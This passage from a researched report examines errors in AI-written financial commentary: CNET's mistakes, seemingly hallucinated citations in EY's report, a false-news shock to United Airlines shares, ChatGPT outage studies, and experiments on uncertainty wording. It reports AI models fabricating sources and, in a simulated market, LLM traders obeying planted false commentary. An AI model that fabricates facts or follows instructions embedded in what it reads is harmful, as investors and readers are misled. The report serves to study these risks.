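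These errors arose because the engine misdescribed basic finance, not because of a stale figure or faulty feed. CNET published them even though its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, had said that an editor with relevant expertise reviewed and fact-checked every story. A fluent explanation with round numbers is easy to approve, and Futurism suggested that editors who handle a lot of such text may stop reading closely.

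The 53% includes minor corrections, so it overstates the rate of serious factual errors. Some corrections replaced phrases that were not original, and Guglielmo said that only a "small number" of articles needed substantial correction. The minor errors included incomplete company names and transposed numbers, according to The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content*. AP had credited its template software with eliminating transposed digits, but a newsroom that replaces templates with a language model may lose that benefit.

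CNET's rate is also higher partly because CNET audited every article, which finds errors that no reader would have reported. The engine is now several generations old, so the rate doesn't show how often current models make errors, but the same kind of audit would still work. A publisher that audited a random sample of its AI-written commentary, and published the results with its definition of an error, would give readers better evidence than AP or Bloomberg has given.

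### A market size with no traceable source

Many of the journalism scandals of 2026 had little to do with markets. Recent cases in *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list kept by the trade magazine *Press Gazette*, include a column by a fake author and a quotation that was actually an AI summary of a politician's views. A case closer to market commentary is the consulting firm EY's report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes.

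EY's report, published in December 2025, valued the global loyalty economy at $200 billion. One source it cited was a *Forbes* article, but the link led to an error page. Stokel-Walker, in *AI hallucinations appear to be creeping into consulting reports*, could not establish that the article had ever existed. The report also cited McKinsey for the claim that customers never redeem 30% to 50% of their points. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, said that the cited McKinsey report does not exist and suspected that EY had picked up the reference from another website. GPTZero also alleged that 60% of the EY report's references were hallucinated. EY did not respond to requests for comment.

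The $200 billion figure may be correct, but a reader cannot find out who measured it, when, or what they counted. The report gained authority as others cited it. The *Canberra Times* referred to it in an article that more than 60 Australian newspapers republished, and GPTZero said that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity had begun citing the report's data. A commentator who found the number in several places might think it had been independently confirmed, even though every mention could trace back to the same report.

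Broken references do not prove that a machine wrote the text. In November 2026, GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to the consulting firm Accenture. The headline of Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) attributed all 31 to a single "AI report", but also noted that the company blamed human error. According to the article, Accenture attributed the errors in one paper, on agriculture, to people and found no evidence that AI had caused them. The other two papers were not official Accenture publications.

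### What finance professionals believe

Most financial writing goes to clients or colleagues, so outsiders never get to check it. Macabacus, a software firm, surveyed finance professionals about AI-generated errors in this private material. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reported that 62% of respondents believed such an error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year, while the other 38% were confident that none had.

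Macabacus sells tools for checking financial models and documents, so it benefits if firms worry about errors. The headline of its press release, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026), omits that respondents "believe" this happened and that the figure includes errors that reached internal decision-makers. The release gives the firm's number of users, 75,000, but not how many of them answered the survey.

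Many of the 62% had no particular error in mind. Randall reported that 46% chose "probably, but no one noticed". If that means 46% of the 62%, about a third of all respondents had more than a suspicion. If it means 46% of everyone surveyed, only 16% had.

Even if every respondent's belief were correct, the survey would not show how often AI-assisted documents contain errors. If each person handled 200 documents a year and 0.5% of them contained an error that escaped review, about 63% of people would let at least one error through that year. If each person handled only ten documents, an error rate of 9% would give nearly the same result.

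## How markets react to automated, old and false news

An error in automated commentary can move a price only if somebody trades on it. Much commentary repeats figures that professional traders saw hours or weeks earlier, but some investors trade on old news. In at least one case, a false story seems to have held down a share price for a week.

### Small investors trade on automated stories

Three accounting researchers, Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu, used AP's automated earnings stories to measure whether automated stories affect trading. An article's effect is usually hard to measure because newspapers cover a company when something has happened to it, and traders may be reacting to the event instead of the article. AP's automation largely avoided this problem. AP covered more companies because software had made stories cheap to produce, not because the companies' results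 had become more newsworthy (Simmons, 2017). The stories also appeared a few hours after each company's press release and contained only public information.

AP added companies in stages from October 2014, generally starting with the larger ones, so in each quarter the researchers could compare firms that already had automated coverage with firms that were still waiting for it or never got it. This method is called difference-in-differences. If trading after earnings announcements rose by 15% at the covered firms and by 4% at the others, the estimated effect of the articles would be the difference, 11 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the articles. Trends before automation were similar for every group except 23 firms that AP added at the end of 2015, and leaving those out did not change the results.

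The sample covered companies whose earnings AP had not reported before automation. Foster School of Business' *I, Robot Journalist*, an account of the published paper, counts 2,268 of them, with a median market value of $250 million. After automated coverage began, trading in a company's shares following an earnings announcement rose by 11% on average. Nieman Lab reported 38%, but that figure came from an earlier version of the study. Simmons and Foster School of Business both give 11%, so that is the figure to cite.

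The extra trades probably came mostly from individual investors. Brokers often fill small customers' orders away from the exchange at prices a fraction of a cent better than the quoted price, which lets researchers identify many of these trades. Market depth, the number of shares people can trade without moving the price, also rose. The researchers found no evidence that the articles sped up or slowed down price discovery, the process by which a price comes to reflect new information. Professional traders have the results within seconds, so the price has usually moved before an automated story appears.

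The study is good evidence that people trade on automated commentary even when it contains nothing new. But it measures the effect of coverage, not of errors, so a story as wrong as AP's report of a 71% fall in Netflix shares would count as just one more article. The finding on price discovery suggests that a story misreporting published results would be unlikely to move the price for long, because professionals already have the right figures. Small investors who traded on the error would be more likely to lose money. The study did not test this. AP's templates also stuck to figures, so the study can't show how investors respond to the causal explanations a language model might add.

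### A bankruptcy story that lost its date

In September 2008, an old article mistaken for news moved the share price of United Airlines' parent company. The *Chicago Tribune* had accurately reported in December 2002 that the company had filed for bankruptcy. On September 7, 2008, the article appeared without its original date among the most viewed business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper, and Google News then indexed it. The next morning, an analyst at Income Securities Advisors found the article through Google and treated it as new, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The firm sent a summary to Bloomberg's terminal service, which many traders watch all day.

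*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs what happened next. United's shares had closed at $12.30 on the previous trading day.

| September 8, 2008 | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 a.m. | The firm sends its summary to Bloomberg | $11.85 |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline citing the article appears on Bloomberg terminals | Recovering |
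| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | Halted |
| 12:30 p.m. | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

The shares fell as much as 76% from the previous close and ended the day down 11.2%. They hit their low three minutes before the Bloomberg headline, so the headline cannot have started the fall. The summary sent at 10:53 is the more likely trigger.

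Nobody in this chain made up a fact. The article was accurate in 2002 and was missing only its date. It gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at about $12, which was a clue that it was old. When a language model retrieves an undated page, software could sometimes detect that the page is old by comparing any price in it with the current one.

### How long the false story lasted

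To measure how long the effect lasted, Carvalho and colleagues had to estimate what United's shares would have done without the story. Airline shares move with the stock market, with other airlines and with the price of oil, so the researchers modelled United's return in each 15-minute interval as

r(United) − r(f) = c + β₁[r(market) − r(f)] + β₂[r(airlines) − r(f)] + β₃[r(oil) − r(f)] + e.

Here r(f) is the return on a risk-free investment, c is a constant, and e is the part the three influences do not explain. Carvalho and colleagues estimated the β values from data for March 3 to September 5, 2008, the last trading day before the story spread. United's shares typically moved by about 1.9% for each 1% move in the market, holding the other influences fixed, and the model explained about 40% of the variation in their returns. From September 8 onwards, the researchers put the actual returns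 on the market, airlines and oil into the model, set e to zero, and added up the predicted returns to estimate how the share price would have moved that week without the false story.

The estimate becomes less certain as the days pass, because unexplained movements add up. The typical unexplained movement was 1.3% per interval, and a trading day has 26 intervals. After three days, two standard errors therefore come to

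2 × 0.013 × √78 ≈ 0.23

in logs, or about 20% below the predicted price. United's shares were still below that line when the third session ended. They came back within one standard error on the sixth session and reached the predicted price on the seventh. Over the rest of the first week, the average gap was 19%.

The model treats everything unusual about United that week as an effect of the false story, which is a strong assumption for the week before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Carvalho and colleagues therefore added a measure of bank shares to the model, but this hardly changed the predicted path. They also checked whether traders had become wary of the stock and made it harder to buy or sell. Trading volume stayed at or above normal, and after the first day the gap between buying and selling prices was close to usual. None of their explanations for the slow recovery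 fitted the data well.

Shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways also fell, by between 25.6% and 31.8% at their lowest points that morning, and closed between 2.5% and 5.3% down. They too took about a week to return to the prices the model predicted. Investors seem to have read a rival's bankruptcy as bad news about the whole industry, even though losing a competitor could have helped the other airlines. At the closing prices, the five companies together had lost more than $500 million in market value.

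Two earlier hoaxes followed a similar pattern on the first day. In 1999, a fake Bloomberg web page reported a takeover of Pairgain Technologies. The shares rose by more than 30% and closed up 10.3%, even though the hoax had come to light during the session. In 2000, a fake press release announced that Emulex would restate its earnings. Its shares fell by more than 58% before trading stopped, but they closed down 6.5%. The hoaxers may have traded on their own lies, so these cases are weaker evidence than United's of how markets react to false news. A closing price also reflects whatever else happened that day.

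The United case shows that correcting a false story does not always reverse its effect at once. Most errors in AI commentary are unlikely to cause a similar fall. A sudden bankruptcy can wipe out shareholders, so anyone who believed the story had a reason to sell within seconds. A wrong growth rate or an invented reason for a 1% fall gives readers much less reason to trade quickly. *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011), a shorter account of the case, suggests that a week is a long delay for a share price but probably too short to affect companies' investment decisions.

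### Old news that was true

The United story was false by the time people read it. Commentary more often repeats old facts that are still true, and investors can react to those too. One Sunday in 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page article about potential cancer drugs from EntreMed, a biotechnology company. *Nature* and several newspapers, including the *Times* itself, had reported the breakthrough more than five months earlier. EntreMed's shares still rose from $12.06 at Friday's close to $85 at Monday's open. They closed near $52 that day and kept closing above $30 over the following three weeks.

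Huberman and Regev (2001) concluded that enthusiastic public attention had raised EntreMed's share price without any new information. Other biotechnology shares rose too. The higher price was not necessarily a mistake, however. Carvalho and colleagues point out that the old findings could still affect EntreMed's future profits, and that many investors may have missed them the first time. The case shows how much the prominence of news can matter, but it is an extreme example, which Huberman and Regev studied because the reaction was so large.

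In *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, Tetlock (2011) measured how stale ordinary news stories were by comparing each story's text with the previous ten stories about the same company. One simple way to compare two stories is to divide the number of distinct words they share by the number that appear in either. If two stories use 120 distinct words between them and share 90, their similarity is 0.75.

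Share prices reacted less to stale stories than to fresh ones, so investors partly recognized old news. But when a price moved on the day of a stale story, it tended to move the other way over the following week. As a hypothetical example, if a repeated story pushed a share up by 2% and half a percentage point of that gain later disappeared, that half point would be an overreaction. Individual investors traded more aggressively when the news was stale, and the reversals were larger in shares they traded heavily. This fits the AP evidence that small investors respond to information professionals already have.

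Tetlock's result is probably more relevant to everyday AI commentary than the United or EntreMed cases, because it concerns average reactions to repeated news. If a model presents September's house prices as new in December, the likely harm is a small trade or a slightly high offer, not a crash. Stale news may also be harder to detect when a language model writes it. A measure based on shared words can identify a reprint, but it would classify last month's figures as fresh if a model restated them in entirely different words. Fedyk and Hodson note that Bloomberg terminal readers already face over a million articles a day, most of which contain few or no new facts. Some of these are reprints, and others recombine old news, as most generated market summaries do.

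### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

Researchers rarely know which investors use a chatbot or what it tells them, but they can see when it stops working. If an outage has nothing to do with the stock market, a change in trading while it lasts probably reflects the loss of the chatbot. Two studies used outages in this way and found similar changes in trading, but interpreted them in opposite ways.

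| | Cheng and colleagues | He |
|---|---|---|
| Outages of ChatGPT | 8 major ones, February to August 2023 | 21 full ones, 2023 to 2024 |
| Trading during outages | About 6% lower overall | 5.6% lower among individual investors |
| Effect of a trade on the price | Smaller | Smaller |
| Price volatility | Lower | Lower |
| Interpretation | Investors had less information to trade on | Investors stopped making the same mistakes together |

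Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that trading fell most in the shares of companies that had released news just before or during a ChatGPT outage. This suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news. They also found that, in the long run, share prices reflected more information about companies when investors traded with the help of generative AI. The number of outages and the 6% figure come from Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, in which Cheng explains that a chatbot can process a long financial statement much faster than a person.

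*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares each ChatGPT outage with the same times of day over the previous five trading days, using 2,340 American shares with many individual traders. Shares moved together less during outages: a single common movement accounted for 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market, compared with 17.0% in normal periods. The paper argues that ChatGPT gives its users similar views, which lead them to make similar trades.

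Well-informed investors should often agree, so similar trades are not necessarily bad. He therefore looked at what happened to prices afterwards. Good information should move a price permanently, while the effect of an overreaction should fade. When ChatGPT was working, prices tended to fall further in the few minutes after heavy selling by individuals and partly recover within days, which is consistent with an overreaction. That pattern disappeared during outages, but none of the differences between outages and normal periods was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

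By contrast, individuals' purchases did significantly worse over three days when made during a ChatGPT outage than at other times. If anything, ChatGPT seems to have improved their buying. The evidence in He's paper therefore supports the narrower conclusion that ChatGPT may have encouraged individuals to oversell together.

In He's study, the signs of overreaction were weaker for companies with more recent news, measured by the number of company events in the previous 30 days. He suggests that ChatGPT gives more varied answers when it has more information. If so, commentary on obscure companies may be the most uniform as well as the least reliable. He could not see what users asked or what ChatGPT replied, so this explanation is a guess.

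An outage also doesn't show what investors were using the chatbot for. Some were probably writing trading software. *AIDA* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency markets, recorded thousands of AI outages and found that they delayed new trading programs while existing ones kept running as usual. Who uses the tool may matter too. *Generative AI and Asset Management* found that hedge funds using generative AI earned abnormal returns 3–5% a year higher than those that did not, while other kinds of fund saw no significant gain. Another version of the paper puts the hedge funds' advantage at 2–4%.

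For market commentary, the main limitation of these studies is that an outage removes both ChatGPT's correct answers and its errors, so they estimate the combined effect of everything investors do with it. Trading could fall by 6% whether the missing answers were right or wrong. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 are also out of date, and an investor who loses one today can easily switch to another.

### A market where every trader reads the same false commentary

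Cheng told Lee that if nearly all investors relied on a single AI tool, there would "only be one voice in the market", and false information could mislead everyone. A team that included the financial economist Andrew Lo tested a version of this idea by simulation. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) first asked whether different models make the same trades.

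They split each trade into two parts. One responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and pushes the price in the right direction. The rest comes from anything else, such as recent trends or the wording of a news item. If these remaining parts are independent, they cancel out across many traders. If they are correlated, they do not. With N traders, a variance of σ² for each trader and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

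(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding more traders shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5 between models. With eight models, the variance would be about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if the models were independent.

The estimate comes from seven models that each responded to 64 made-up market situations. Pairs of models with higher scores on general ability tests had more strongly correlated trades, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. But seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than the usual significance tests imply.

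The researchers then built a market with one asset and ran it for 100 rounds. They set the asset's true value at $100, raised it to $120 a third of the way through and cut it to $90 after two thirds. All the AI traders in a given market used the same model, a version of Claude or Gemini. They traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. A market maker quoted prices, and the price moved in proportion to the excess of buying over selling. The AI traders saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. In these conditions, the price stayed closer to the true value when there were more AI traders.

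In the next experiment, every AI trader also read eight pieces of commentary in every round. In one version, the commentary was vague and pointed in different directions, and the traders still moved the price the right way with every order. In the other version, all eight pieces said the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told traders to use a lower one. Suppose the true value was $120 and the price was $100. A trader that cut the estimate by a quarter would value the asset at $90 and sell when it should have bought.

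When the commentary was false and all the traders were AIs, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet had the highest general ability scores of the three, which fits the paper's title, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

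The simulation depends on assumptions that make the damage larger than it would be in most real markets:

- Every AI trader in a market used the same model and read the same false claims.
- The claims were unanimous, and nobody corrected them in 100 rounds.
- The commentary included an instruction, so the experiment partly measured obedience.
- No informed human investor could profit by trading against the AI traders.

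The last assumption matters a great deal. In the United case, the price recovered from $3 to about $8 before the company's denial appeared on Bloomberg, presumably because some traders doubted the story or thought the shares had fallen too far. The simulation had no such traders when AI traders made up the whole market. Its result is best read as a warning that adding more investors does not average out a mistake if many of them rely on the same wrong commentary.

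Using a wider range of chatbots might not help much either. In the model in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), having more AI providers did not reduce market-wide selling, but making automated trading rules less synchronised did. Different chatbots can also repeat the same doubtful source, as several did with EY's figures on loyalty schemes.

Other experiments suggest that language models do not simply follow the crowd. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes work by Hansen and Lee, who gave models a task designed for finance professionals. Each participant had some private information and could see what others had done. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the humans. However, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings in their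 prompts. These findings are compatible because a model may give little weight to other traders' choices and still rely on a confident opinion in its prompt.

### Finding the price effect of an AI-written error

None of the studies here isolates the price effect of an error written by AI. The AP study and the outage studies measure accurate and inaccurate stories together. People and a search engine spread the United story, and Ross and colleagues deliberately wrote false commentary for an artificial market. AP's Netflix story contained an error, but it appeared alongside the company's real results, so any reaction to the error would be mixed with the reaction to the results.

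A better test would need false statements with known publication times, no other important news about the company, and a model of what the price would otherwise have done. It would also need many cases, because most errors probably have small effects. United's shares typically moved by 6% a day for reasons the three-factor model could not explain. If an AI error moved such a share by 1% on average, researchers would need about

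(1.96 × 6/1)² ≈ 138

independent errors for a 95% interval around that average to just exclude zero. For a calmer share with unexplained movements of 2% a day, they would need about 16. Bloomberg had corrected around three dozen AI summaries by March 2025, but many articles do not concern a single company, and a summary can be wrong without giving anyone a reason to trade.

House prices would be even harder to study because houses sell so rarely. If a chatbot wrongly told buyers that prices in a town had risen by 6%, some might offer more over the following months, but researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from the ordinary differences between a few sales.

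## How readers respond to stated uncertainty

Trading records show what investors did but seldom what they had read. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose the wording and randomly assign who sees it. Several teams have tested whether stating uncertainty informs readers or just makes them distrust the writer. Most of this work covers official statistics or medical questions put to chatbots, and very little covers finance.

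### A range costs less trust than a vague warning

Statisticians and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they expect it to reduce trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this expectation in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Another group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate and was told there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

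| Average rating | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range and the verbal statement both made the number seem less certain, but only the verbal statement significantly reduced trust. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average reader of the verbal statement trusted the number less than about 71% of the people who saw no hedge did, compared with 56% for the range. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source, while the verbal statement reduced it by 0.21 standard deviations.

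People should trust a number less when it may be wrong, but the verbal statement probably made readers too doubtful. The unemployment range extended less than 5% either side of the estimate, and someone who read only "somewhat higher or lower" couldn't know that.

People who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" found the number no more uncertain than people who read "116,000". Adding "around" to a figure in a text about migration made no difference either. So a model can put "around" before every figure in a housing report without making readers aware that the data are uncertain.

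The BBC test used a live article from October 2019, which reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. Some of the 1,531 readers also saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. They rated the figure as slightly more uncertain than other readers did (3.56 against 3.31) but trusted it about as much. The range included the old rate of 3.8%, so unemployment might not have risen at all, but the researchers didn't ask whether readers noticed this.

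In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people and found that, on average, giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. Individuals differ, however. In earlier studies covered by the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2019), ranges suggested honesty and competence to 25–49% of participants, but dishonesty and incompetence to 8–20%.

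### Do readers learn how uncertain the figure is?

A hedge can keep readers' trust without informing them. In *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, Galvão and Mitchell (2022) tested understanding among 3,045 UK adults in November 2018 and 4,201 in August 2020. Everyone read the latest official estimate of annual GDP growth, which was 1.5% in 2018 and −21.7% in 2020. Most groups also saw a description of how uncertain the estimate was.

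The 2018 respondents then judged the chance that GDP had really grown by between 1.2% and 1.8%, choosing from seven answers between 1% and 99%. Past revisions to UK growth had a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, so the right answer was 30%. The 2020 question used an equally narrow range around −21.7%. The table adds each wording's estimated effect to the result for the group that saw only the GDP estimate.

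| What respondents saw | Right answer, 2018 | Right answer, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate only | 10% | 10% |
| The word "about" | 9% | 12% |
| "About" and a warning of revisions | 10% | 14% |
| The same, with a 60% interval | 14% | 17% |
| The same, with a shaded strip | 13% | 13% |
| The same, with a bell curve | 13% | 17% |

Galvão and Mitchell conclude that numerical hedges work better than verbal ones, and the table supports this. But even with the best formats, readers did only about as well as if they had picked at random among the seven answers, which would be right 14% of the time. Most respondents expected the estimate to be more accurate than it was. In both years, about four in five put the chance at 50% or more.

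Answers to another question show this overconfidence more clearly. The average person who saw only the estimate put the chance that GDP had grown by exactly 1.5% at about 50%. By Galvão and Mitchell's own measure of uncertainty, the chance that the revised figure would round to 1.5% was about 5%. They nevertheless take the 50% answer as a sign that the public doesn't accept official figures at face value.

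During the pandemic, many people instead overestimated the uncertainty in growth figures. When shown an estimate without a hedge, they gave ranges of plausible growth rates that were 12 percentage points wide on average, compared with about 8.5 points when shown a 60% interval. A 95% interval based on past revisions would have been only about 3 points wide. Galvão and Mitchell count the narrower answers as an improvement, although they expected the pandemic to cause larger revisions than usual. A range calculated from calm years can make readers too confident just when conditions have changed, and the same could happen with house prices after a sudden rise in mortgage rates.

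None of the wordings made people significantly more likely to blame revisions on mistakes or vested interests. The paper concludes from this that hedging does not reduce trust in the ONS, which funded the research. The test is indirect, because respondents rated their trust in the ONS before they saw the hedge.

The numerical formats mainly helped people who had heard of the ONS, trusted it and knew what GDP was. They did little to improve other readers' estimates of the uncertainty, and purely verbal hedges made those readers' estimates worse. A commentary for first-time buyers may therefore need to explain its range in words as well as give the numbers.

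### Why "likely" means different things to different people

A word such as "likely" has no fixed probability, so readers interpret it according to their own habits and expectations. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people would rely on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% with a phrase containing "most likely".

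"Pretty sure" split readers almost in half. They may have disagreed about the probability it implied, or agreed on the probability but needed different amounts of confidence before relying on an answer. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments for each phrase. If so, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is only four people and could easily be chance. The gap between "pretty sure" and "most likely" is eight people, which is less likely to be chance.

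These differences can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a buyer would save $10,000 by waiting if house prices fall, but lose $30,000 if they rise. Waiting makes sense only if the chance of a fall is above 75%. A commentator who thinks the chance is 65% writes that prices will "likely" fall. A buyer who takes that to mean 85% will wait, and one who takes it to mean 60% will not. Writing "likely (about 65%)" would prevent the misunderstanding, though it wouldn't make the forecast more accurate.

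Galvão and Mitchell cite experiments by David Budescu and others in which people interpreted the probability phrases of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change very differently. Budescu's team recommended printing numbers beside the words.

When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, readers' sense of how uncertain the figure was did not change significantly. Even the widest version stayed within about 10% of the estimate, so perhaps all three looked narrow. Still, a writer can't assume that people will grasp the implications of a wide range such as the −20% to +41% for the small town with nine sales.

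### Hedges in a chatbot's answers

Writers of official statistics usually know roughly how uncertain a figure is, but a chatbot may hedge a sound answer and state a false one flatly. *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance and Trust* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of them wrong. For two of these groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group had no AI.

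| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the AI (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine percentage points but made people less willing to use the system. Impersonal hedges did not reduce that willingness, but their effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. People without the AI did best, as might be expected when half of its answers were wrong.

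Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges helped because the AI was so often wrong that any extra doubt paid off. A more accurate system would give a different result. In the first-person group, a hedge raised the share of people who ended up right by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong (from 43.6% to 52.0%) and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right (from 92.2% to 89.2%). If q is the chance that the AI's answer is wrong, the average effect of a hedge is

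8.4q − 3.0(1 − q),

which is positive only when q is above about 26%. The impersonal hedge gained 15.2 points and cost 11.7, so its break-even point is about 43%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis of groups of fewer than 100 people. But they show how over-hedging does harm. If 95% of a model's answers are right and it hedges all of them, the first-person hedge lowers readers' accuracy by about 2.4 points and the impersonal one by about 10.

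A hedge is more useful if it appears where the model is likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read a model's answers to trivia or exam questions and estimate the chance that each was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

The researchers then paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often the right one had received the higher confidence. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75–78%, but readers of the ordinary explanations scored only 59–60%. The explanations left out much of the information in those probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

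Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long versions had a median of 115 words, while the shortest had about nine and contained only an answer and a hedge. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct. This is a particular danger when data are thin, because three paragraphs about schools, transport and mortgage rates could make a 6% rise from nine sales look better supported, even though they add no sales data.

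When the researchers kept only the cases where the hedge's strength matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most readers knew little about the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time, so a hedge could lead them to doubt an answer without giving them a better one. Someone reading about house prices has more options, such as waiting for the next release or asking an agent for recent sales.

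### Where in the answer to put the hedge

Some statements in an answer are usually more doubtful than others, and it seems natural to show readers which. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tried this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a follow-up to Kim and colleagues' experiment. They gave 192 people eight medical questions. One group saw the AI's uncertainty as a score for the whole answer, another as a score for each step in its reasoning, and a third as red shading on individual words. A fourth group saw no uncertainty.

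More detailed displays of uncertainty did not make people more careful. Shading individual words increased agreement with the AI. Scores for each reasoning step led people to check less themselves, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The displays differed in both design and how they estimated uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail. Word probabilities are also a poor guide to whether a statement is true. A model may split probability between "rose" and "increased" when both are correct, yet assign high probability to a wrong figure. The result is a reason to avoid covering a market report with confidence scores, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a plain sentence such as "this figure comes from nine sales".

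### Do people ignore disclaimers?

Most chatbots display a general warning that AI can make mistakes. Critics object that people stop noticing a sentence that appears under every answer. The one experiment here that included financial text is weak evidence for that objection. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short paragraphs on finance, medicine and AI. The financial disclaimer read "This is general information, not financial advice."

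Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.23 for small text at the end, 3.40 for bold text and 3.26 for a banner at the top, and the differences were not statistically significant. But people who saw no disclaimer gave an average of 3.12, although there was nothing to influence them, so these ratings are weak evidence of what the disclaimers did. Some participants wrote that an AI disclaimer had made the system seem honest about its limits and increased their confidence in it.

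More detailed warnings can lower trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with a set of cards about the risks of using chatbots for health information. Among 500 people, the cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards written specifically about health lowered it further. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Participants had to spend at least five seconds on each card, which few users of a real product would do. Every group saw a warning, so the experiment can't show whether the standard disclaimer has any effect.

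A general warning, even one that everyone reads, doesn't help readers work out which claims to doubt. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in a correct growth figure and 95% confident in an invented reason for it. A warning that lowers both by 20 points leaves the reader at 70% and 75%, still trusting the invented reason more. To reverse the order, the writer has to hedge the reason but not the figure. The matched hedges in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment similarly helped readers separate right answers from wrong ones.

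None of these teams tested a general warning against a specific hedge on the same text, so the case for specific hedges rests on comparing different experiments. A disclaimer may still be useful in other ways, such as reminding users that a chatbot isn't a financial adviser, but it can't replace a sentence about how old a particular figure is or how many sales it is based on.

### Readers with money at stake

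The people in these experiments had little reason to worry about being wrong. Kim and colleagues paid participants $5 for about 20 minutes' work, and Steyvers and colleagues paid $5 or $8. Someone about to spend $400,000 on a house might read a hedge more closely and check it against other sources. In Kim and colleagues' study, 93% of the people without AI reported searching the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw the AI's unhedged answers, a gap that higher stakes might narrow.

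A financial stake can also bias how people read a range. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's views on climate change and gun laws affected how they interpreted ambiguous numerical ranges. Given a range of −20% to +41%, a seller may remember the +41% and a buyer the −20%. People answering questions about tigers or someone else's illness have less reason to read selectively than buyers and sellers do.

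Online experiments also usually last a single session, so they can't show whether someone who sees "based on few sales" every month for a year will stop noticing it, or will learn to heed it because hedged figures often change. Records of real conversations cover longer periods, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they capture what users write next and miss most of their beliefs and later decisions.

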